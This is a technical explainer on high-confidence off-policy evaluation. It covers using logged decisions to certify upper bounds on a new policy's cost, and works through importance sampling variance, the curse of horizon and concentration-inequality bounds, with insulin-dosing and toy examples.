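# High-confidence off-policy evaluation: certifying from logged data that a new policy respects a cost limit

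## What a pre-deployment certificate on cost claims

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods that use records of decisions made under one decision rule, or policy, to bound how badly a new one would do before anyone uses it. Each bound comes with a stated chance that it is wrong. Thomas formally stated the problem in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), and gave lower bounds on a policy's performance. Reversing the sign gives an upper bound on a cost, such as injuries, overdoses or money lost.

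The methods matter most when testing a new rule could itself cause harm. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, using a formula called a bolus calculator to set the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A doctor could test whether a new calculator is safer than the current one by giving it to patients and counting episodes of low blood sugar, but this could expose them to the harm she wants to prevent. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses this problem as a test case, with a simulator of human metabolism in place of patients. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses a similar problem in ship navigation through the Singapore Strait, which is too crowded for a controller to learn by trial and error. In both cases, people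 already have years of records from the rule now in use.

### States, actions, costs

At each step of such a problem, the decision-maker observes a state s (current blood sugar and the carbohydrate in the coming meal), chooses an action a (a dose) and receives a reward r, a number measuring how well things are going. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. An episode is one complete run of decisions (one day in the insulin study), and the horizon T is the number of decisions in an episode.

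A Markov decision process is the standard model of this situation. It consists of the possible states and actions, the chances of starting in each state, the chances of moving from one state to the next after each action, and the rewards. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c at every step and a ceiling on the average total:

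J_C(π) = E_π[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here E_π is the average over episodes run under π, J_C(π) is the expected cost of π, and d is the cost limit. The aim is to collect as much reward as the limit allows.

One could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and maximize the result. Thomas and colleagues object that somebody must then pick the weight, and its scale depends on quantities the user doesn't know. A limit is in units the user understands. In the simplest case, c is 1 if the harm happened during the episode and 0 if it did not, so J_C is the probability of harm per episode. The user only needs to be able to recognize harm in a record.

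Papers total costs in different ways, so a reader comparing published limits should check which definition each one uses. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up costs over a fixed horizon, as above. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds them up over an infinite horizon, discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a cost incurred after a hundred steps counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, so the same limit d permits more harm late in the episode.

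The behavior policy, π_b, produced the logged data D, which consist of n episodes, each with its states, actions, rewards and costs. The target policy, π_e, is the new policy, which nobody has run.

### The guarantee

A certifying procedure A takes the data D and returns either a policy or the answer No Solution Found. It satisfies the guarantee at level δ if

Pr( A(D) returns a policy π with J_C(π) > d ) ≤ δ.

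Thomas and colleagues write this as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a is the procedure and g is any measure of undesirable behavior that is positive when the behavior is unacceptable. The line above is the case where g(π) = J_C(π) − d and No Solution Found counts as acceptable.

The probability is over the draw of the dataset D. If a hospital could repeat the same year a thousand times, with the same kind of patients and the same calculator but different chance outcomes, and ran the procedure on each year's records, then with δ = 0.05 we would expect at most about 50 of those years to end with a policy above the limit. For any one returned policy, J_C(π) is a fixed number that is either above d or not, so the guarantee does not mean that this policy is safe with probability 0.95. The probability that a policy is unsafe given that it passed is a separate quantity, which can exceed δ.

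People often misread a confidence bound as a probability about the policy, and Thomas illustrates the mistake with a story. An executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance, and the researcher computes 0.8. The researcher should report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, not that performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. The 95% describes how often the method produces a correct bound. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) makes the same point about calling a policy "safe", which describes our belief given the data rather than the policy itself.

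The error rate must also stay at or below δ however patients respond to doses, because the analyst doesn't know how they respond (if she did, she could compute J_C directly). Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, states this requirement for a target policy that the analyst fixes in advance and a behavior policy with known action probabilities. A procedure is sound if it issues a certificate with probability at most δ in every environment where the target policy fails to improve on the logged one. Wang also proves that for some logs no sound procedure can issue a certificate with probability above δ, even when the target policy is an improvement. More episodes of the same kind would not help.

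This is why No Solution Found has to be a possible answer. It means that the evidence is too weak to certify the policy, not that the policy is dangerous. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select logged episodes for a policy to imitate, and try to certify that at most a quarter of them went over the cost budget. They succeeded on four of fifteen simulated benchmark tasks. On the other eleven they used a selection without a certificate, and on eight of those the resulting policy still kept within its budget. One should also check what a certificate covers, since theirs applies only to the training data, and they measure the policy's cost afterwards.

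A procedure that always answered No Solution Found would satisfy the guarantee, which limits one kind of error but doesn't ensure that the procedure is useful. The formulation also requires a fallback, usually the policy already in place. Thomas and colleagues concede that it may not be viable when a new decision must be made and no old rule exists.

### A small example

In a simple example, each episode has T decisions between two actions. The behavior policy picks each action with probability 0.5, while the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. An episode ends with cost 1 with probability 0.02 and cost 0 otherwise, regardless of the actions taken. The cost limit is d = 0.05, the permitted error probability is δ = 0.05, and the log holds n = 10,000 episodes, about 200 of which will have cost 1.

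Assuming that the actions don't affect the cost is a simplification. It makes J_C = 0.02 for every policy, so the target policy is well within the limit, and any failure to certify it comes from the method or the data. But the analyst doesn't know that the actions don't affect the cost. As far as she knows, the costs could be concentrated in episodes that the target policy would produce often but the log rarely contains.

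### Estimates, bounds and limits

An estimate of J_C is a single best guess. An upper confidence bound is a number U(D), computed from the data, such that Pr(J_C(π_e) ≤ U(D)) ≥ 1 − δ. To certify the target policy, the procedure returns it only if U(D) ≤ d. If the policy's true cost is above the limit, the procedure can return it only when U(D) ≤ d < J_C(π_e). In that case the bound has failed, which happens with probability at most δ.

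The upper bound on a policy's cost can be far above the estimate, even when the data come from running the target policy itself. Suppose 2 of 100 episodes are costly, or 200 of 10,000. The estimate is 0.02 in both cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1, puts the upper bound at the estimate plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 100 episodes the bound is 0.142, so the result is No Solution Found. With 10,000 it is 0.032, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the policy passes. The gap between estimate and bound is wider still, often much wider, when the data come from another policy.

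The limit can be absolute or relative. The small example uses an absolute limit of at most one harmful episode in twenty, regardless of the current rate. An absolute limit is awkward in the insulin case because no treatment rules out low blood sugar entirely, so Thomas and colleagues instead require that the new calculator not increase its prevalence over the physician's initial policy. Wang likewise compares the target with the deployed policy. A relative limit avoids the argument about what rate is tolerable, but it carries over any flaws in current practice. If the present policy harms one patient in five, a certificate that the new one is no worse gives little reassurance.

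The two kinds can also give different answers on the same facts. In the small example, both policies have an expected cost of 0.02, so the target easily meets the absolute limit but fails a relative rule that requires a strict reduction. Under that relative rule, a valid procedure would wrongly certify the target at most 5% of the time, however long the log. If the analyst instead accepts a small increase, say 0.01, enough data can settle whether the target passes.

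Neither kind of limit requires the best policy. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn to make such sequences of decisions) concerns a stronger guarantee, that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy comes within ε of optimal. Steier (2025) surveys these guarantees in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. They concern reward, so a policy that meets one may still break a cost limit. They also take a lot of data. Thomas cites an algorithm that needs roughly 10^17 time steps to give such a guarantee on a toy maze similar to his own four-by-four grid. On his grid, his methods delivered a high-confidence improvement after about 10^3. I suspect most theorists would agree that much of that gap exists because improving a policy is a much weaker requirement than making it near-optimal.

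### What has to be true

The error probability δ covers the luck of the draw in D and nothing else. Everything else enters as a premise:

- The analyst knows the probability with which the behavior policy chose each logged action.
- The behavior policy gave some chance to every action that the target policy may take in the same state (support).
- Nothing missing from the log swayed both the choice of action and the cost (no hidden causes).
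- The upper bound really does err with probability at most δ, for data of this kind and this amount.
- The analyst settled on the target policy before looking at the data that test it.
- The environment responds to actions after deployment as it did during logging.
- The cost c measures the harm that people care about.

All seven hold in the small example by definition, but they can fail in the insulin clinic. If a calculator always gives the same dose for the same meal and blood sugar, the log has no record of any other dose, so support fails for a calculator that would give a different one. Thomas's methods allow for a decision-maker that sees only part of the state, as long as the behavior policy acted only on what the log records. A patient who felt shaky may have broken that condition by cutting the dose without recording why. Change over time is harder to deal with, and Thomas's examples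 are a robot whose joints have worn since the data were collected and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug. Finally, a cost measure that counts only low blood sugar leaves out the slower damage from years of raised insulin. Thomas and colleagues judge that damage minor by comparison, but a certificate on that measure would not limit it.

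## Reweighting logged episodes, and why long horizons defeat it

Importance sampling estimates the cost of a target policy by averaging the costs in a log after weighting each episode. An episode gets more weight if the target policy would produce it more often than the behavior policy did, and less if it would produce it less often. The method needs no model of how patients or ships respond to actions, but its estimates get rapidly worse as episodes get longer.

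### Why the environment cancels

Write τ for an episode and C(τ) for its total cost. The probability of the episode under a policy π is the chance of its starting state times, for each step, the chance of the action and the chance of the environment's response:

P_π(τ) = p(s_1) × π(a_1|s_1) P(c_1, s_2|s_1, a_1) × … × π(a_T|s_T) P(c_T|s_T, a_T)

The analyst knows the π factors for both policies, but not p or P. The target policy's expected cost is the sum, over all possible episodes, of probability times cost. Multiplying and dividing each term by the episode's probability under the behavior policy gives

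J_C(π_e) = Σ_τ P_{π_e}(τ) C(τ) = Σ_τ P_{π_b}(τ) × [P_{π_e}(τ) / P_{π_b}(τ)] × C(τ)

The ratio in brackets has p and every P factor once on top and once below, so they cancel. What remains is the importance weight:

w(τ) = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T, where ρ_t = π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

So J_C(π_e) equals the average of w × C over episodes that the behavior policy produces, and the analyst can estimate it from the log as (w_1C_1 + … + w_nC_n)/n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value over possible logs is exactly J_C(π_e). The cancellation doesn't rely on the Markov property, because the environment's factors would be the same in the numerator and denominator even if the next state depended on the entire past. The equality does rely on support, because the sum omits the costs of episodes that the behavior policy could never produce.

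In the running example, A is the action that the target policy favors and B is the other one. Each A multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An episode with four As and one B has weight 1.8^4 × 0.2 ≈ 2.1, because the target policy would produce that sequence about 2.1 times as often as the behavior policy.

### What the weights do to the variance

The average weight is 1 at every horizon, but the average squared weight grows with the horizon. For one decision it is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. Decisions in the example are independent, so for an episode of T decisions it is 1.64^T. The effective sample size is the number of episodes, n, divided by this average. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, prove that when costs lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is at most one over the effective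 sample size. The table gives the figures for the log of 10,000 episodes, including the standard error (the typical size of the chance error).

| Horizon T | Average squared weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Standard error of the cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.8 | 6,100 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 18.9 | 840 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 141 | 357 | 71 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 127,000 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

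At T = 5 the estimate is still usable, since the true cost is 0.02 and the limit is 0.05. At T = 20 the standard error is four times the limit, and even a log of 100,000 episodes would be only about as informative as five episodes run under the target policy.

The estimate is also usually too low. About two-thirds of the target policy's 20-decision episodes contain at least 18 As, but a log of 10,000 episodes contains about two of these, and only one episode in fifty has a cost. In roughly three logs out of four, no costly episode has more than 16 As, and the estimate then averages less than 0.003 when the true value is 0.02. The average over all logs is correct only because a few logs give estimates that are far too high. A single costly episode with 19 As adds 1.4 to the estimate, which should be a probability. Underestimating reward may lead the analyst to pass over a good policy, but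 underestimating cost makes the policy look safer than it is. An upper bound on cost therefore has to allow for large weights that happen not to appear in the log.

Analysts usually compute the effective sample size from the logged weights, which also misses the rare episodes with the largest weights. In the example, a typical log of 10,000 episodes of 20 decisions has two episodes with 18 As and none with more. Its weights give an effective sample size of about 8, while the true value is 0.5. The problem can be even worse with continuous actions such as doses, because the variance of the weights is sometimes infinite.

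### Per-decision and weighted versions

A cost at step 3 cannot depend on the decision at step 10, so multiplying it by the ratio from step 10 only adds noise. Given everything up to step t, the later ratios average to 1, so the analyst can drop them without changing the average. Per-decision importance sampling does this, and estimates the cost of each episode as

ρ_1 c_1 + ρ_1ρ_2 c_2 + … + ρ_1ρ_2…ρ_T c_T

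Per-decision weighting remains unbiased. It changes nothing in the running example, because the cost arrives at the end. If each of 20 steps instead carried its own 0.001 chance of a cost of 1, per-decision weights would cut the variance about eightfold, and 100,000 logged episodes would be worth about 39 episodes run under the new policy instead of 5. Shortening the episode by four decisions would help about as much.

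Per-decision weights can also raise the variance. Suppose there are two decisions under the same two policies, with a cost of 1 at the first step whatever the action and a cost of 8 at the second step if the action is B. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the total cost by the product of both ratios. If the second action is A, the total is 1 and the second ratio is 1.8. If it is B, the total is 9 and the second ratio is 0.2. The total times the second ratio is 1.8 either way, so the second decision adds no variance. The per-decision version applies the second ratio only to the second cost, which gives 1 after an A and 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 after a B. After multiplying by the first ratio, the variance is 2.07 for the ordinary version and 3.12 for the per-decision one.

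Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, give two-step examples of this kind, and in one of them per-decision weights double the variance from 0.12 to 0.24. They attribute the increase to the covariance between the weighted rewards of different steps. They also prove that per-decision weights cannot increase the variance if, at every step, the weighted reward tends to be large when the weight is large. They expect this to hold when the target policy is near optimal, since such a policy favors episodes with high reward. But a good target policy also avoids costly episodes, so large costs tend to occur in episodes with small weights, as in the example above.

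The weighted version, also known as self-normalized importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

(w_1C_1 + … + w_nC_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

The self-normalized estimate always lies between the smallest and largest logged cost, so a single episode cannot push an estimated probability above 1. As Metelli and colleagues note, it typically has a smaller variance than the ordinary estimate. It is biased, though the bias vanishes as the log grows. With one logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's cost, which on average equals the behavior policy's cost. When a few weights dominate, the estimate still leans toward the behavior policy's cost, so a dangerous new policy can look about as safe as the one already in use.

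### What the curse of horizon says

Researchers call this exponential growth of error with episode length the curse of horizon. Liu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the environment, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially with T once episodes are long enough, at a rate that depends on how different the two policies' action probabilities are. They also prove that almost every weight shrinks toward zero exponentially. In the running example, the typical weight falls by a factor of 0.6 with each decision, so at T = 20 it is about 0.00004, and the average depends almost entirely on a tiny share of episodes.

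The per-decision version has the same problem if costs keep arriving throughout the episode and the discount factor γ is close to 1. Its variance grows only as T² if γ times the largest one-step ratio is at most 1. The largest ratio in the example is 1.8, so γ must be 0.56 or less. At that discount, a cost three steps away counts about a sixth as much as an immediate one, which rules out most uses where harm builds up slowly.

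Those results describe particular estimators, and another might do better with the same log. In *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014) study how well any estimator can do. They start with a single decision among K actions, where the analyst knows both policies but not the rewards. With n logged decisions, the mean squared error of importance sampling is (V_1 + V_2)/n, where V_1 comes from the randomness of the reward after each action and V_2 from differences between the weighted average rewards of the actions. They prove that for large n no estimator can have a worst-case error much below V_1/n. An estimator that averages the rewards of each action separately, then weights the averages by the target policy's probabilities, avoids V_2 and approaches V_1/n. But it needs data on the actions, and its error can stay large until n is around K/2.

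To extend this to sequences, they treat an entire episode as one action. In the running example, V_1 is then 0.0196 × 1.64^T, which is about 98% of the variance of importance sampling. At T = 20 there are also about a million possible sequences of actions, so a log of 10,000 episodes leaves nearly all of them unseen. This extension lets each sequence have an average cost unrelated to that of any other, which fits an analyst who assumes nothing about how actions lead to costs. If costs depend only on the current state and action, one episode is informative about many others. In that case, Liu and colleagues show that the variance can grow as slowly as T² when the analyst replaces the product of ratios with a density ratio, provided that the density ratio is bounded and she knows it. The curse therefore applies to importance weights in general, but it applies to every method only when the problem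 has too little structure to exploit.

### A log that looks rich but is uninformative

Having few states does not always make off-policy evaluation tractable. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a corridor with two lanes that look identical to the analyst. At each step the agent can continue in its lane or take one of two gates, one leading to the upper lane and the other to the lower. Two candidate environments differ only in which lane the agent reaches if it continues at the first step. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in the upper lane and 3/4 in the lower lane. The target policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4, and the analyst has to work out which.

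The behavior policy chooses uniformly at the first step. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 if it has not yet used a gate, and otherwise repeats its most recent gate with probability 2/3. Gates reset the lane, so only episodes that continue to the end without using one carry information about the first step. The share of such episodes falls by a third with each extra step.

Estimating the target policy's value from this log to within 1/8 with error probability δ takes a number of episodes proportional to (3/2)^T × log(1/δ), for any horizon T of at least 3 and δ up to 1/4. A 90% chance of success requires 43 episodes at T = 4, 28,441 at T = 20 and 143,982 at T = 24, whereas seven episodes of the target policy would be enough at any horizon. This is true even though the log is good by the usual measures. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6 at every step. After the first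 step, each lane holds at least a third of the episodes, and the rest of the logged episode gives statistical evidence about which lane the agent is in. The analyst also knows both policies and both candidate environments exactly, and can use unlimited computation. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the main theorem.

The result is a worst case constructed for the proof, and it needs both a hidden state and a behavior policy whose choices depend on its own history. Both conditions are common in practice. A doctor often repeats the treatment she tried last, and the chart doesn't record everything about the patient. The assumption about evidence is also weak, because it averages over the histories that lead to the same hidden state. Jajoo leaves open whether requiring evidence after each particular history would make the problem tractable, and notes that positive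 results exist for systems in which the influence of the past fades quickly.

### Target policies closer to the log

Keeping the target policy close to the behavior policy is the simplest remedy. If the target picks A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average squared ratio falls from 1.64 to 1.04, and 10,000 episodes at T = 20 are worth about 4,600 episodes instead of half an episode. At 0.7 they are worth about 510. But at T = 200, the log is worth about four episodes even for the 0.6 policy. To keep the log's worth constant, the gap between the two policies has to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so an episode ten times as long allows a gap about a third as large. Only decisions where the policies differ count, because the ratio is 1 wherever they agree, so a target policy that changes one decision per episode effectively has a horizon of 1.

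Qiu, Kuang and colleagues at Uber and Stanford take this approach to its limit in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026). They want to know how late food deliveries affect customers' orders in the long run. The log doesn't record customers' beliefs or satisfaction, and they point out that general methods then have a variance that grows exponentially with the horizon. They therefore estimate only the rate at which the outcome would change if the share of late deliveries moved slightly from its current level. This takes one weight per delivery instead of a product of many, applied to the customer's behavior over the next K periods. Ignoring everything after that introduces a bias, but the bias shrinks exponentially in K if the effects of a delay fade exponentially. They checked the method in a simulator and could not publish results from company data. The method estimates a slope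 at the current policy, which does not bound the cost of a policy some distance away.

An analyst can also shorten the horizon by assuming that a cost depends only on the last few decisions and dropping the older ratios. With a window of five decisions, the log of 10,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of about 840 at any T. The assumption is true in the running example. If it is false, the resulting error does not shrink as the log grows, so a certificate that relies on the assumption must include it as an extra premise.

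### Designing the log for later evaluation

Someone who expects to evaluate new policies later can choose a behavior policy that makes this easier. If the behavior policy in the example had picked A with probability 0.7, the 10,000 episodes at T = 20 would be worth about 310. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives the behavior policy that minimizes the variance of the estimate. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π_e(a) × |q(a)|, where q(a) is the average outcome of that action. The analyst doesn't know q, so they learn an approximation from old logs and then collect new episodes with the resulting policy.

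When the outcome is harm, this recipe is awkward because the ideal behavior policy takes harmful actions more often than the target policy does. Suppose that action A always costs 0.01 and action B always costs 0.11, and that the target policy picks B a tenth of the time, for an average cost of 0.02. The ideal behavior policy picks B with probability 0.55. Every logged decision then gives a weighted cost of exactly 0.02, with no variance, but the average cost while collecting the data is 0.065 per decision. That is more than three times the target policy's cost and above the limit of 0.05.

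Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the behavior policy for logging that minimizes the variance of the estimated reward, subject to an expected cost of at most (1 + ε) times that of the target policy. The target policy always meets this constraint, so the best behavior policy gives a variance no higher than running the target directly. The estimate remains unbiased. They report that even with ε = 0 their method reduced both variance and cost compared with running the target policy.

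This safety is relative to the policy under evaluation. If the target policy is dangerous, the constraint allows logging that is just as dangerous, and nobody yet knows the target's cost, because the certificate was meant to establish it. Chen and colleagues choose a relative limit because there may be no policy that satisfies an absolute one. The gains they report are also for estimating reward rather than cost. In the two-action example, where the aim is to estimate the cost itself, ε = 0 means the behavior policy can pick B at most a tenth of the time, and the best policy under that constraint is the target policy. Allowing 50% more cost than the target policy (ε = 0.5) cuts the variance by about two-thirds.

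## Turning an estimate into an upper bound on cost

The margin between an estimate of cost and its upper bound comes from a concentration inequality. This limits how far the average of n independent numbers is likely to be from their true mean, using facts such as the range of values they can take. Here the numbers are the weighted costs X_i = w_iC_i, one per logged episode, and their true mean is J_C(π_e). Each lies between 0 and b, the largest possible weighted cost. In the running example an episode costs at most 1, so b is the largest possible weight, 1.8^T.

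### Three standard inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. For weighted costs with average X̄, the margin is b times what it is for numbers between 0 and 1, so that with probability at least 1 − δ

J_C(π_e) ≤ X̄ + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At T = 5, b is 18.9, and an estimate of 0.02 from 10,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.251, five times the limit. At T = 10, the same estimate and number of episodes give a bound of 4.39, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

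The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form that Maurer and Pontil proved, also uses the sample variance V:

J_C(π_e) ≤ X̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The range now matters less, because b is divided by n instead of √n. At T = 5 the three terms are 0.020, 0.013 and 0.016, which add up to 0.0495, just under the limit of 0.05. A log with an estimate of 0.021 would fail, and so would roughly half of all logs collected the same way. At T = 10 the terms are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.307, which add up to 0.373, well over the limit. Most of that comes from a kind of episode that the log probably doesn't contain, with ten As, a cost of 1 and a weight of 357.

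The last term can be a problem even without reweighting. Haroon and Fleming point out that with 100 episodes of the deployed policy and a total cost between 0 and T, this term dominates the bound no matter how low the observed costs are. At δ = 0.05, it is 8.7% of T.

Anderson's inequality uses every logged value. It rests on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true distribution function stays within ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the one in the log. With the values sorted as z_1 ≤ … ≤ z_n and z_0 = 0, the lower bound on the mean μ is

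μ ≥ z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) × min(1, i/n + ε), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

In effect, the lower-bound formula moves a share ε of the probability from the largest logged values to zero. It depends on the largest logged value but not on b, which helps when b is very large. An upper bound does depend on b, because it moves the same share from the smallest values up to b. In the example at T = 5 this gives 0.277, which is worse than Hoeffding's bound. Anderson's inequality also requires identically distributed values, so all the episodes must come from one behavior policy.

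### Cutting off the largest values

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, wanted a lower bound on reward, and combined the strengths of Bernstein and Anderson. They replace each weighted return X_i by Y_i = min(X_i, c) for some cutoff c. This can only reduce the mean, so a valid lower bound on the mean of the Y_i is also a valid lower bound on the mean of the X_i. But the Y_i lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to them with c in place of b:

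μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here Ȳ and V_Y are the average and sample variance of the truncated values. A low cutoff reduces the mean too much, and a high one loosens the bound by widening the range of the values. The cutoff can't depend on the values that go into the bound, so the procedure uses a twentieth of the episodes to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. Thomas contrasts this with an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues, which is only approximate because it sets c to the fifth-largest weight in the same data. The theorem also allows a different cutoff for each episode, so it can combine logs from several behavior policies. It requires nonnegative values, so if returns can be negative, the analyst must first shift them by a known lower limit and undo the shift afterwards, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

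They tested the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The log had 100,000 episodes of up to 20 decisions, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, while the largest possible, if the most extreme ratio occurred at every step, was about 10^9.4.

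| Method | 95% lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two are useless because every return is at least 0. (They imply a largest possible value nearer 10^9.2 than 10^9.4, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) The best cutoff was around 100, low enough to cut off some of the values that did occur.

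### Why the cutoff is unsafe for costs

The same truncation makes an upper bound on cost too low, because it reduces the mean, and an upper bound on the reduced mean need not lie above the original mean. In the running example at T = 10, suppose the analyst truncates the weighted costs at 5 and then applies the empirical Bernstein inequality. In a typical log, the bound drops from 0.373 to 0.015, which is below the true cost of 0.02, because truncation removes about two-thirds of the estimate. If the true cost were 0.06, the bound would typically be about 0.03, and the policy would pass despite exceeding the limit.

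Smoother ways of shrinking large weights have the same problem. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) derives a family of upper bounds on a policy's risk that includes a variant of the hard cutoff and a logarithmic shrinkage. The sign convention is worth checking before applying such a formula. If a good outcome counts as −1 and a neutral one as 0, shrinking the weights raises the estimated risk, which is cautious, but if harm counts as +1, shrinking them lowers the estimate and understates the harm.

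If an episode can cost at most C_max, the analyst can get an upper bound on cost by bounding the unspent amount, C_max − C_i, from below. The analyst computes the weighted values w_i(C_max − C_i), uses truncation to get a lower bound L on their mean, and reports C_max − L as the upper bound on cost. Thomas stresses that the subtraction has to come before the weighting, because subtracting the weighted costs from C_max gives values with a long lower tail, where truncation does not help. Subtracting first also treats any action missing from the log as costing the maximum.

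The repair adds a lot of variance. The repaired estimate differs from the direct one by C_max times the gap between 1 and the average logged weight, and that gap is zero on average but noisy in any one log. At T = 5 the variance per episode rises from 0.24 to 10.7 and the bound from 0.0495 to 0.125, so the policy that passed with the direct estimate now fails. The repaired bound would need about 98,000 episodes to reach the limit, compared with about 9,800 for the direct one. A cutoff doesn't help at T = 5, because one logged episode in 32 has the largest weight, and truncating that weight loosens the bound more than the lower variance tightens it.

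The table gives upper bounds for the running example with 10,000 episodes, assuming that the estimate and sample variance equal their expected values. The repaired bound uses the best cutoff for each horizon. In practice, an analyst would have to use some of the data to find that cutoff.

| Horizon T | Hoeffding | Direct empirical Bernstein | Repaired, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.251 | 0.0495 | 0.125 |
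| 10 | 4.39 | 0.373 | 0.470 |
| 20 | 1,560 | 110 | 0.90 |

The direct bound is better when b is moderate and harm is rare. When b is very large or unknown, the repaired bound is better, but it may then be close to the maximum cost. An analyst who computes both and reports the smaller has two chances to be wrong, so they should either choose one in advance or run each at δ/2.

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, show that for some problems the extra data requirement is unavoidable. They consider a single decision where an analyst must show that at most a share u of outcomes exceed a budget. On the problems they construct, the number of logged decisions needed is proportional to u for a method that uses the full log, and to 1 − u for any method that uses only the weighted indicators of outcomes within budget. With u = 0.01, the second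 method needs about 99 times as many decisions. This is because the weighted indicator is zero for every outcome over budget, whichever action led to it, so the method can't identify that action. The running example needs only about ten times as much data because both bounds share the term in b, which makes up more than half of the direct margin.

Storing two more numbers alongside the in-budget summaries, the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights, is enough to recover the direct bound exactly.

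### Exact and approximate bounds

The bounds so far are exact, meaning their error rate is at most δ for any distribution that meets the stated conditions. Approximate bounds are much tighter but rely on an extra assumption. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large enough samples, and puts the 95% upper bound at about X̄ + 1.645 √(V/n). The bootstrap draws many new samples of size n from the logged values, with replacement, and computes the bound from the spread of their averages. The usual version, BCa, also corrects for bias and skew.

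Thomas and colleagues compared the t-test and BCa with the truncated bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with mean 100 and a long upper tail, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and counted how often it exceeded 100 over 100,000 trials. The truncated bound never did, so it is much looser than it needs to be in this case. The t-test erred less than 5% of the time for small samples and approached 5% as they grew. BCa stayed around 5%. When Thomas repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

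These results are for lower bounds. The t-test is cautious there but overconfident for upper bounds. When a log contains too many heavily weighted episodes, the average and the variance are both high, so the lower bound subtracts a wide margin from a high average. When the log contains too few, both are low, so the margin is narrow and the upper bound is too low. In the running example, the t-test typically gives an upper bound of 0.028 at T = 5 and 0.048 at T = 10, so the policy would pass in both cases. But by my calculation, the bound falls below the true cost in about one log in ten at T = 5 and about one in three at T = 10, instead of the intended one in twenty.

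The gamma distribution is also a mild test. Its skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) is 1.4, while that of the weighted costs at T = 10 is about 190. The bootstrap also can only resample episodes that are in the log. Costly episodes with ten As account for 35% of the estimate on average, but four logs in five contain none.

Thomas and colleagues call procedures built on approximate bounds "semi-safe". They argue that if the environment drifts over time, assuming that the average is normally distributed may be a small error compared with assuming that the future will resemble the past. That seems right for a large log with moderate weights, but with heavy weights, the error in the example is several times δ even without drift.

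### Self-normalized bounds

The inequalities above don't apply to the self-normalized estimate, because it is biased and is not an average of independent values. The estimate never leaves the range of the logged costs, though, so a bound based on it might not need b. Thomas uses the bootstrap to compute a bound, which gives up the exact guarantee.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove an exact lower bound on reward for single decisions. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2, the target policy's average reward is at least

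B × (v̂ − ε) − √(x / 2n)

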